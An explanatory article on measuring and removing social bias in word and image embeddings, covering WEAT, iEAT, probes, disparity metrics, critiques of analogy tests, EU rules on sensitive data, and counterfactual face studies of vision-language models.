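# Removing social bias from word and image embeddings

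## What does it mean for a word or image embedding to be biased?

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a computer model uses to represent a word, a text or an image. Search engines, translation systems, photo classifiers and chatbots all use embeddings because programs can compare lists of numbers but not meanings. Models learn these numbers from enormous collections of text and pictures, and the numbers carry associations from those collections about gender, race, age and other social groups. Since about 2016, researchers have been trying to measure and remove such associations. They have not always meant the same thing by "bias", and much of the later disagreement over whether removal works comes from these differences in meaning.

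### From text and pictures to numbers

The simplest embeddings are static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. They rely on an old idea in linguistics that words that appear near similar words have similar meanings. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) used a typical set, made with a method called GloVe. The method counted which words appeared together within a ten-word window in a web crawl of about 840 billion words, then compressed those counts into 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million distinct words.

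Two words can therefore end up close together even if they don't often appear side by side. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse", since writers tend not to mention a nurse's gender when it is the expected one. Counting only these phrases would associate nursing with men. But the vector for "nurse" is still closer to "female", because the other words that appear around "nurse" also appear around female words.

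The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the vectors, so only their directions count. The result runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite). In an invented example with two-number vectors, "nurse" is (3, 4), "woman" is (4, 3) and "man" is (5, 0), and each vector has length 5. For nurse and woman, the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For nurse and man, the cosine is 15/25, or 0.60.

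Subtracting the vector for man from the vector for woman gives (−1, 3), the direction along which the two words differ. Projection, as used here, removes the part of a vector that lies along that direction. For nurse, that part is (−0.9, 2.7), and removing it leaves (3.9, 1.3), which has a cosine of 0.95 with both woman and man. The two cosines are equal because woman and man define the direction and have equal length. How projection affects the thousands of other words that also carry gender is an empirical question.

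A static embedding gives each word a single vector, so "grandfather" has the same vector whether it means a relative or is the verb in "to grandfather a regulation". Context-dependent text embeddings avoid this by computing a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the sentence around it. Language models such as BERT, and the larger ones behind today's chatbots, use this kind of embedding.

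Image encoders turn pictures into vectors, and many learn to do this without labels. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2021) examined two such encoders. The first, iGPT, learns by predicting the next pixel of an image, and the second, SimCLRv2, learns by comparing altered copies of its training images. Both learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures, mostly from the web. Objects and people appear together in patterns, as words do in text. For example, men appear more often with ties and suits, and women with flowers in casual settings. Image-text models such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, train an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned pictures, so that a photograph and a sentence describing it get nearby vectors in a shared space. A user can then search photographs by typing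 a word such as "executive", and the model's associations with that word affect whose faces come up.

Most developers start with an encoder that has been pre-trained, or given general training on a very large dataset, and then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for one task. According to Steed and Caliskan, HireVue, whose software assessed job candidates' video interviews, used vision and language models of this general kind. Developers can use less computation by leaving the encoder unchanged and training a small classifier on its embeddings. A classifier trained to predict a protected attribute, meaning the social category whose influence someone wants to remove, serves as a probe. If it predicts applicants' gender better than chance, the embeddings contain information about gender.

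### Three things that go by the name of bias

Association bias means that one group's embeddings are closer to certain concepts than another group's are. For example, female names may be closer to family words and male names to career words. The standard test for it, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), compares average cosine similarities. Leakage is how well a probe can predict the protected attribute from the embedding. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) uses the term for text classifiers. Downstream disparity is a difference between groups in the errors or outcomes of a system built on the embeddings. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hiring classifier that rejects qualified women at a higher rate than qualified men.

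These may not always occur together. For example, a company might sort CVs with an encoder that turns each CV into an embedding and a classifier that uses the embedding to decide whom to interview.

The encoder might place "woman" near "family" and "man" near "career", while the company gives it only lists of programming languages and certificates that are equally common among male and female applicants. A probe can't predict an applicant's sex from those lists, and the classifier can be equally accurate for both sexes. In this case the encoder has only association bias, which involves words that don't appear in the CVs.

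Suppose the company now embeds whole CVs, some of which mention women's football clubs or men's choirs. Suppose also that one number in the embedding records the applicant's gender perfectly, and that this number is zero for every word about work or family, so that "woman" and "man" are equally close to all of them. A probe can then predict gender with 100% accuracy, which is leakage, but there is no association bias. If the classifier gives that number no weight, it can still make the same errors for men and women, so there need be no disparity either.

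A numerical example can show disparity without the other two. Suppose the encoder learned mostly from men's CVs and so measures women's skills less accurately. It places "woman" and "man" equally close to every job, and it reduces each CV to a single score, high or low. A hundred men and a hundred women apply, and half of each group can do the job.

| | Qualified, high score | Qualified, low score | Unqualified, high score | Unqualified, low score |
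|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Women | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

Fifty men and fifty women score high, so a probe cannot predict gender from the score. If the company interviews only the high scorers, it turns away 5 of the 50 qualified men and 20 of the 50 qualified women.

An appendix to *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* derives that, when the data contain groups and labels in equal numbers, zero leakage would satisfy three common definitions of fairness. One of them is equality of opportunity, which requires that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance whatever their group. The guarantee holds only if gender is unpredictable among the qualified applicants as well as in the whole pool. The table is balanced in this way, but 45 of the 75 qualified high scorers are men, so the score helps predict gender among qualified applicants. Leakage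 among examples with the same label is called conditional leakage.

Removing an association can even widen a disparity in accuracy between groups. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) describes an imaginary population of northerners, easterners, westerners and southerners in which each group uses another group's name as a term of abuse. Southerners, for instance, say "northern" when they mean something bad. A sentiment model will learn that "northern" is negative. Removing that association makes the model worse at judging the sentiment of what southerners write and doesn't help northerners, who never use the word. Debiasing a group's name improves accuracy for that group only if its members use the name more than others do, or differently. Cabello and colleagues looked for support for that assumption in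 the social-science literature and found little.

In practice, the association bias of word vectors might still correlate with disparities in the systems that use them. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested this across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish. They raised and lowered the vectors' association bias, then measured the effect on hate-speech detection and on coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. The WEAT score and the disparity had a moderate positive correlation in a few conditions, but no correlation or a negative one in most. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) also found no reliable link across 19 context-dependent models.

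Association tests predicted application errors poorly in part because the words didn't match. There is little reason to expect a test on career terms to predict errors about something else. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, drew the words for the association test from the application's own test data and found moderate to high correlations for some applications but little or none for others. According to Cabello and colleagues, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* that leakage was uncorrelated with performance gaps between groups of authors. A method that improves one of the three quantities therefore needs to be tested separately on the other two.

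Which of these matters depends on the type of harm. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way. Allocational harm occurs when a system withholds something from people, such as an interview or a loan. The false negatives in the table are allocational harms. Association bias can cause representational harm even without a classifier. For example, in 2016 Google Translate translated two Turkish sentences with the same genderless pronoun as "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". Leakage by itself harms no one in the hiring example, but it lets a later classifier use the attribute.

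Gendered associations still affect the output of newer systems. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) told nine language models (eight small open ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash) that someone had walked past a cosmetics store, or another place or thing associated with one gender, and asked for the person's likely gender. The models answered "female" 34.8% of the time when the prompt mentioned a female-associated concept, compared with 14.2% when it mentioned no such concept. Across all concepts, passing by shifted the answers 73% as much as taking part, for example by shopping at the store. The associations in older GloVe vectors matched the researchers' male or female labels for all 124 concepts. The experiment shows that models can apply a stereotype to a person without evidence, though it does not measure disparities in hiring or other outcomes.

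### Is an accurate association an error?

Calling an association biased requires a baseline, which can be either the data or an ideal world. In an example from Cabello and colleagues, a model may associate "man" with soccer more strongly than the data do. Only that excess is an error relative to the data, but the whole association is an error relative to an ideal world, where it would not exist.

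Facts about the world explain much of the gender association in word embeddings. For example, the vector for "nurse" is closer to female words than to male ones, and most nurses are women. Caliskan and colleagues scored 50 occupations by how much closer each word was to female words than to male ones, then compared the scores with the share of women in each job in 2015, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The correlation was 0.90. The same procedure for first names that both sexes use gave a correlation of 0.84 with 1990 census data.

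The 0.90 correlation is weaker support for the accuracy of embeddings than it looks, because it doesn't measure whether the gaps between jobs are the right size. An embedding that doubled every association would have the same correlation. The figure also varies with the set-up. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found 0.57 for 62 occupations in British official statistics. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) found that embeddings reflect both who does each job and people's stereotypes about it, and that they match the stereotypes more closely. After the occupation figures were accounted for, the remaining variation in the embedding still correlated at 0.65 with the remaining variation in the stereotype ratings.

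In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the first version of their study, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) argued that embeddings should record stereotypes. Stereotypes about occupations would be bad in a program that evaluates job applicants, but useful in one that reads historical job advertisements to infer whether men or women did the work. "Eliminating bias is eliminating information", they wrote, and they preferred to leave what a system has learned about the world unchanged and govern how it acts on that knowledge. They added that prejudice can return through proxies, features correlated with an attribute such as gender, and that ideas of what counts as prejudice change. The 2017 paper drops most of this argument but keeps the remedy of explicit rules about acceptable behaviour.

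Bolukbasi and colleagues disagreed. They granted that a biased embedding might capture useful statistics in special cases, but still advised developers to "err on the side of neutrality" because they worried that using such embeddings would amplify bias. In their hypothetical example, someone searches a university directory for computer science PhD students, and two pages differ only in the names John and Mary. If the vectors tie computing to male names, the search engine ranks John's page higher and makes Mary's slightly harder to find. Even accurate statistics about the share of men in the field don't justify this ranking, because both pages already identify the person as a computer science student. Using those statistics adds no relevant information and widens the gender gap. To the objection that one should debias society instead, Bolukbasi and colleagues replied that computer systems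 should at least not make the bias worse.

The two camps agree about the job applicants but disagree about who can be trusted to recognise which kind of task an embedding is being used for. An embedding is published before anyone knows how it will be used. Leaving the associations in therefore means relying on every later developer to add the right rule, while removing them makes the embedding less useful to the historian. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of language model tests in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*. When a model is given "The woman worked as" to complete, it is unclear whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. More than half of the 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed have this ambiguity. They also note that a model can recognise the stereotype about women and shopping only if it represents the fact that people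 associate the two.

Researchers can now partly test whether a system can keep such knowledge and still act well on it. Language models often do badly on questions where a difference between groups ought to matter. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models decide whether group membership was relevant to a question before answering it. This method scored best at recognising relevant differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test, which suggests that the models could often recognise the difference but had been defaulting to equal treatment. The result gives some support for governing behaviour rather than deleting knowledge. However, giving the models the correct first-stage judgement did not always improve their final answers, and some answers marked correct depend on contested views, such as whether to raise the share of Black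 Americans among university teachers.

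## How is bias in an embedding measured, and how reliable are the tests?

Most tests of association bias descend from a psychology experiment called the Implicit Association Test. People sort words or pictures into paired categories as fast as they can, and psychologists treat faster sorting as a sign that a person associates the paired categories. For example, most people are quicker when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones. Caliskan and colleagues created WEAT by replacing reaction times with cosine similarities. They wanted to show that psychologists' findings reappear in word vectors, but researchers later used WEAT to predict bias in embedding spaces. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues describe this change of purpose as "a somewhat muddy logical journey".

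### The Word Embedding Association Test

WEAT needs four lists of words. The target sets X and Y represent the groups under comparison, such as eight male and eight female first names. The attribute sets A and B represent two concepts, such as eight career words and eight family words. Each target word w gets a differential association, which is its average cosine similarity to the words in A minus its average cosine similarity to the words in B:

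$$s(w,A,B)=\text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

A name with a positive score is closer to the career words than to the family words. The effect size d then compares the two groups of names:

$$d=\frac{\bar{s}_X-\bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

Here s̄ with the subscript X or Y is the average differential association of the names in that group, and σ is the standard deviation of the associations of all the names in both groups.

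Suppose two male names have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and two female names have associations of −0.02 and −0.06. The male average is 0.08 and the female average is −0.04, a difference of 0.12. The four scores lie 0.08, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.08 away from their overall average of 0.02. Squaring these distances, averaging them and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.063, so d is 0.12/0.063, or about 1.9. Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, which gives a d of about 1.6. By convention, 0.8 is a large effect. When the groups are equal in size and the sum of squares is divided by the number of scores, d can't exceed 2.

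A permutation test then checks how easily an arbitrary grouping of the same names could produce such a difference. It pools the names and splits them into two equal groups in every possible way. Four names allow six splits:

| First group | Second group | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.06 | −0.02, −0.06 | 0.12 |
| 0.10, −0.02 | 0.06, −0.06 | 0.04 |
| 0.10, −0.06 | 0.06, −0.02 | 0.00 |
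| 0.06, −0.02 | 0.10, −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.06, −0.06 | 0.10, −0.02 | −0.04 |
| −0.02, −0.06 | 0.10, 0.06 | −0.12 |

Of the six possible splits, only the real grouping gives a difference as large as 0.12. If the real grouping is counted, the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. No other set of four scores could give a lower p-value. Three names per group allow 20 splits and eight per group allow 12,870, so longer lists can give much smaller p-values. The formula in Steed and Caliskan counts only splits with a larger difference than the real one, which would make the p-value zero in this example. This hardly matters with eight names per group, but it is badly misleading with one or two.

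Steed and Caliskan, whose iEAT applies the same formulas to images, warn that a non-significant result does not show an absence of bias, because significance generally increases with the number of items. They also warn against comparing d with effect sizes from the human test, because that test measures individual people. d can also be large when the cosines differ only slightly, and in the example it would still be 1.9 if every association were a hundred times smaller.

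### Bias directions, probes and outcomes

Projecting a single word's vector onto a bias direction gives that word a score. Researchers often use the first principal component of the differences between several pairs of words, such as "woman" and "man", as the direction. The score is the inner product of the word's vector and the direction, after the direction is scaled to length 1. The invented vector for "nurse" in the previous section, (3, 4), scores 2.85 on the direction (−1, 3). Dividing this score by the length of the "nurse" vector, which is 5, gives a cosine of 0.57. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proposed the undivided score under the name relational inner product association, or RIPA.

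Probe accuracy, the usual measure of leakage, is how often a probe predicts the right group for embeddings it was not trained on. It needs to be compared with a baseline, because if 70% of applicants are men, a probe that always predicts "man" is right 70% of the time. A probe that does no better than the baseline may be too weak to find information that a better probe would find.

One measure of downstream disparity is the true-positive-rate gap, the difference between groups in how often a system accepts qualified people. In the hiring table of the previous section, the company interviewed 45 of 50 qualified men and 30 of 50 qualified women, so the gap is 30 percentage points. The demographic parity gap is the difference in acceptance rates regardless of qualification. It is zero in the same table, because 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women got interviews. A report that gave only the demographic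 parity gap would therefore omit the disparity among qualified applicants. When a system chooses among many classes, such as occupations, researchers often compute the true-positive-rate gap for each class and take the root mean square of the gaps, which gives large gaps extra weight.

Image search needs another measure because it ranks pictures instead of accepting or rejecting them. Skew is the natural logarithm of the ratio between a group's share of the top results and its share of the whole collection, or some other target share. If half the photographs show women and half show men, but the top ten results for "executive" show eight men and two women, the skew is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for men and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for women. A skew of zero means the group appears at its target share. Many studies report only the highest value for any group, called MaxSkew, which is 0.47 here.

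### Word lists and word frequency

To measure how gendered a word like "professor" is, researchers must choose other words to represent gender. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) scored 320 professions with ten different pairs, such as she/he and her/his, and checked whether the pairs agreed on which way each profession leaned. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.45 for a measure of the same form as WEAT's differential association, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for a measure based on each word's nearest neighbours. Changing the pair often reversed the direction of a profession's measured bias, and results differed even among "professor", "professors" and "Professor".

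*Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (2021) reports that Antoniak and Mimno (2021) examined 178 gender pairs from earlier work and found that the choice of pair can greatly affect a bias test's result. The vectors can also change with the random seed used in training.

Testing WEAT on single word pairs is harsher than its normal use, which averages over whole lists. Researchers can also measure how much a score still depends on the choice of words. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) allowed for the make-up of its word lists by using a bootstrap, which recomputes a score many times on random redraws of the data. If a result depends on two or three words, the scores will vary widely. However, a bootstrap can't correct for relevant words missing from the list.

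Word frequency is a separate problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed mathematically that WEAT can find bias in a neutral word if one attribute word is more common than the other. In common types of word embedding, frequent words tend to have longer vectors, and cosine similarity divides by length. Suppose a neutral word of length 3 has an inner product of 3 with both "he" and "she", but "he" has length 5 and "she" has length 4. The cosines are then 0.20 and 0.25, and the neutral word appears female. Ethayarajh and colleagues thought that this often goes unnoticed for gender because words such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common. But the pronoun "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times in the English Wikipedia text used in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023).

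Valentini and colleagues found that frequent words tended to score as male in two widely used sets of vectors, GloVe and word2vec, and that rarer words scored as female in GloVe. To test whether this pattern came from the language itself, they shuffled all the words of Wikipedia at random, which kept each word's frequency but destroyed its context, and trained new vectors on the result. Averaged over five shuffles, frequent words still scored as male, with large effect sizes for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. Since shuffled text contains no stereotypes, the measure must have produced the pattern.

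One proposed alternative to measuring bias with word vectors is to count co-occurrences directly. The score is the natural logarithm of a word's share of the words near female terms divided by its share of the words near male terms. If "nurse" makes up 4 in 10,000 of the words near female terms and 1 in 10,000 near male terms, the score is ln 4, or 1.39. This measure showed no clear dependence on word frequency, though it had a slight male skew at all frequencies and was noisy for rare words. It also misses indirect associations, and phrases such as "male nurse" can distort the score, a problem that word vectors partly solve.

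### Analogy tests

The most famous evidence of bias in word vectors came from analogies. To complete "man is to king as woman is to…", a program calculates king − man + woman and looks for the nearest word, which should be "queen". The same calculation completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" with "homemaker", and Bolukbasi and colleagues used that analogy in the title of their paper.

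Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard software cannot return any word from the query. "Man is to doctor as woman is to doctor" was therefore an impossible answer. They removed the restriction and repeated the queries on the same widely used vectors:

| Query | Standard answer | Answer without the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| man : doctor, woman : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
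| he : doctor, she : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : computer programmer, woman : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The right-hand column doesn't show that the vectors are neutral either. Without the restriction, the program also completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "king", and its accuracy on a standard set of analogies falls from 74% to 21%. It often repeats a word from the query whether or not gender should change the answer. Analogies are therefore a poor test with or without the restriction. Nissim and colleagues agree that embeddings contain human biases but recommend other evidence.

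Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a second method, which relied less on hand-picked queries because it searched for pairs of words that differ in the same direction as "she" and "he". After Nissim and colleagues lifted its restrictions, it still gave "nurse" for "he is to doctor as she is to…". But its answer for "man is to doctor as woman is to…" changed from "midwife" to "gynecologist", which the original search had excluded because it considered only the 50,000 most frequent words. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to judge which analogies were stereotypes, but the instructions gave doctor/man and nurse/woman as an example of a stereotype, which may have influenced the answers.

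Researchers can also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues re-examined a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues that presented "Christian is to familial as Muslim is to warzone" as a biased analogy. "Warzone" was, on average, the 7,172nd answer on the program's list. The top answers were "familial", "domestic" and "marital".

### Can WEAT be repaired?

Ethayarajh and colleagues' second objection to WEAT concerns very short lists. If each target set contains a single word, the standard deviation is always half the difference between the two scores, so d is always 2 or −2. When they compared "door" with "curtain", "door" was more male with "masculine" and "feminine" as the attribute words, but more female with "man" and "woman". Both results had the maximum effect size and a p-value of zero. "Dog" and "cat" also gave an effect size of 2 for one pair of attribute words, although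 their association scores differed by only 0.001.

The p-values of zero in this demonstration are weaker evidence against WEAT than they look. With one word in each target set, there are only two ways to split the words, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/2 when the real grouping is counted. None of these results would then have been significant. The original WEATs used between 6 and 32 words in each target set. The reversal between "masculine/feminine" and "man/woman" remains an objection, and is another case of sensitivity to word lists.

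Ethayarajh and colleagues wanted RIPA to replace WEAT, partly because they considered it robust to the choice of word pairs. RIPA's kappa of 0.42, slightly below that of the WEAT-like measure, is evidence against that robustness. RIPA also requires words that come in pairs, as *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) notes. Most first names and pleasant words lack the kind of obvious counterpart that "man" has. RIPA also scores words individually, even when an association is undesirable only in aggregate.

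Another response is to keep WEAT and correct the embedding first. In many language models, the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated words have a high cosine similarity. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured an average cosine of 0.997 between randomly chosen vectors from GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019. Their correction, called whitening, subtracts the average vector μ and rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction:

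$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction. Ono and colleagues ran the ten original WEATs on seven models from before 2022, with and without whitening. For the models that give a word a different vector in each sentence, they averaged that word's vectors over up to 20 sentences.

After the correction, 12 of the 70 results lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. GPT-2 had appeared to associate weapons with pleasantness more than it did musical instruments (d = −0.87), but the corrected result showed the expected stronger association for instruments (d = 1.05). Eight of the 12 results that lost significance came from tests comparing European-American and African-American names. On the longest of these lists, d for GloVe fell from 0.95 to 0.24, though its other two race results remained significant. GloVe's d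 for the association of male names with careers fell only slightly, from 1.72 to 1.63.

The case for whitening is strong for GPT-2, because whitening also made its cosines match human ratings of word similarity much better, raising the correlation on one standard test from 0.26 to 0.62. For word2vec, whose vectors were already well spread out, the same correlation fell slightly, from 0.69 to 0.66. Three of word2vec's ten WEAT results still changed significance, but there is little reason to think the new results are more accurate than the old ones. Ono and colleagues also couldn't explain why race results tended to shrink. A bias that disappears after whitening is therefore better described as fragile than as false.

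### Labels for gender and race

WEAT can use names as stand-ins for groups, but a probe or a true-positive-rate gap requires a label for each person. Few photographs or texts include the person's own statement of their gender or race, so annotators or other models usually guess from appearance, names or pronouns. The resulting label records how someone appears to others. That may be the right label for studying discrimination by appearance, but it is the wrong one for measuring how a system treats people who identify with a group and don't look the way annotators expect.

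Errors in the labels usually make a gap look smaller. In the hiring example, the company interviewed 90% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women. If a random 10% of the gender labels in each group were wrong, the measured rates would be 87% and 63%, and the gap would shrink from 30 points to 24.

Broad categories can entirely hide gaps between the groups within them. If a system accepts 80% of applicants from one Asian group and 40% from another of equal size, it accepts 60% of "Asian" applicants overall, which could equal the rate for white applicants. Most of the studies described here also divide gender into two categories, which Valentini and colleagues list as a limitation of their work.

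Companies that want accurate labels may need sensitive personal data. European data protection law restricts the processing of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation but not gender or age. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them or put them on the market under their own name). The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved this exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to providers of other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI systems. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an overview from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

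The processing must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the organisation applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
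- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

For the newly covered organisations, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The extension allows but does not require them to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems must do so, but for uses such as hiring this duty applies only from 2 December 2027. Article 4a lets them use sensitive data before then to prepare. The ban on access by other parties may make outside audits difficult.

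### Photographs in which only the face changes

Synthetic data, which Article 4a treats as a first resort, can also solve a problem that accurate labels do not solve. Photographs of men and women differ in clothing, setting and pose as well as in gender, so a difference in a model's answers could come from any of these. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to change only the face. They chose eight real photographs for each of six occupations (CEO, doctor, lawyer, teacher, nurse and cook) and made ten versions of each photograph, one for every combination of five racial categories and two genders, for a total of 480 images.

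The edits were mostly confined to the face, with an average change of 0.141 inside the face region and 0.022 outside it. On a subset of the images, GPT-4o identified the intended race and gender 97.9% of the time. Facial expression changed in 12.1% of the images, but excluding those images left the pattern of results for perceived safety almost the same.

Chen and colleagues gave the images to five models from 2024 and 2025 that can answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These tests measure downstream behaviour and do not examine the embeddings directly. In the first task, the researchers showed the model two versions of one photograph and asked which person seemed to earn more, which seemed better educated, or which it would rather approach for directions. Each question used 2,160 pairs, and each pair was shown in both orders. The researchers discarded 19.2%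 of the comparisons, mostly because the model refused to answer.

The models tended to choose male faces for income and female faces for safety. In 79% of the pairings between two demographic groups, Gemini chose the same group more than 90% of the time for income, compared with only 3% of pairings for safety. However, the prompt told the models to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements were stereotypes. A model could produce these results by following that instruction, even if it would not apply the stereotypes otherwise, so this task is weak evidence of how a model would behave in ordinary use.

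The other two tasks did not have this flaw. When the models estimated a salary range from a single photograph, they gave higher estimates for male faces. A female face on a body photographed as male might look odd and distort the answers, so Chen and colleagues checked the images where the edited face matched the original person's gender. The gender gap was 11.2% in those images, compared with 12.9% overall. DeepSeek-VL2 often chose the same option for everyone, so its very small disparities do not show that it was fair.

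In the last task, which came closest to a real decision, the model was given a job title, a short biography and a photograph, and recommended a salary. Chen and colleagues combined 50 biographies with all 80 images for each occupation, for a total of 24,000 cases. Changing only the face could change the recommended salary, but the size and even the direction of the effect depended on the model and the job. Some models recommended much lower salaries for non-white CEOs, while in other occupations the racial gaps shrank or reversed. Gender gaps were usually smaller.

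Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers with its answers on VisBias, an earlier test that used ordinary, unedited photographs. Its salary estimates differed less between groups on the edited images. The researchers measured how far each group's answers departed from the overall pattern, and for salary this figure fell from 11.7 to 4.7 for men and from 19.4 to 3.9 for Black people. Clothing and background may therefore account for much of the disparity found in tests with ordinary photographs, although the two sets of pictures also show different people. For education, however, the figure for Black people rose from 2.5 to 4.9. All 480 images come from 48 hand-picked photographs, so the study is better evidence that a face can change a model's answer than of how often this happens in practice.

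## What did Steed and Caliskan find in image models?

In 2021, Steed and Caliskan introduced the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT), the first systematic test for social bias in image encoders that learn without labels. They offered no method for removing the bias and called mitigation for this kind of pre-trained encoder "a challenging open problem". Later work suggests that brightness and colour, as well as stereotypes, can affect iEAT scores, which matters to anyone using the test to judge a removal method.

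### From lists of words to sets of pictures

iEAT keeps WEAT's formulas but replaces the four lists of words with four sets of images, such as pictures of men, women, careers and families. A word has a meaning of its own, but a pixel doesn't, so iEAT uses one vector for each whole picture.

Steed and Caliskan built 15 tests based on the human Implicit Association Test. They generally reused the pictures from the human version, but where it used words, they looked for pictures of those words in CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled photographs, or on Google Images. For example, they represented "male" with pictures for "man", "son", "father", "boy", "uncle", "grandpa" and "husband", and aimed for about five pictures per word. They took the first search results that showed only the person or object, preferably against a plain background, and rejected drawings and anything with text or a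 watermark. Pictures of families had to show equal numbers of men and women.

Abstract ideas were harder to find pictures for, because a search for "pleasantness" returned mostly cartoons and pictures of the word itself. Steed and Caliskan therefore used concrete words that people in an earlier experiment had rated as very pleasant or very unpleasant, such as "rainbow" and "sunset" or "morgue" and "vomit". This gave them 55 pleasant pictures and 55 unpleasant ones.

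An encoder processes a picture in a series of steps, or layers, and the output of any layer can serve as an embedding. Steed and Caliskan chose the layers that had worked best when other researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise objects. In iGPT this was the 20th of 48 layers, averaged over all positions in the picture to give 1,536 numbers. In SimCLRv2 it was the 2,048 numbers that the main network produces just before an extra layer used only for pre-training. Steed and Caliskan expected such layers to contain the most bias, because stereotyped pictures usually involve particular objects, such as sports equipment in pictures of men.

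### Eight of fifteen human biases

At least one of the two encoders reproduced the human bias in 8 of the 15 tests. The table gives d for those eight and for the race test, with p-values in brackets.

| Association tested | Images per group | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 (0.07) | 1.69 (<0.001) |
| Men career, women family | 40 | 0.62 (<0.01) | 0.74 (<0.001) |
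| Men science, women liberal arts | 40 | 0.44 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.67) |
| White people tools, Black people weapons | 6 | 0.86 (0.07) | 1.38 (<0.01) |
| The same, with modern objects | 6 | 0.88 (0.06) | 1.28 (0.01) |
| Other people pleasant, Arab-Muslims unpleasant | 10 | 0.86 (0.02) | 1.06 (<0.01) |
| Light skin pleasant, dark skin unpleasant | 7 | 1.26 (<0.01) | −0.19 (0.71) |
| Thin people pleasant, fat people unpleasant | 10 | 1.67 (<0.001) | −0.30 (0.74) |
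| White people pleasant, Black people unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 (0.85) | −0.57 (0.83) |

The eight tests cover six different social biases. One of the eight, the test of flowers and insects, measures a harmless association and served as a check on the method. Two others are versions of the weapon test. The original objects included a cutlass and a Walkman, so Steed and Caliskan added a version with modern objects.

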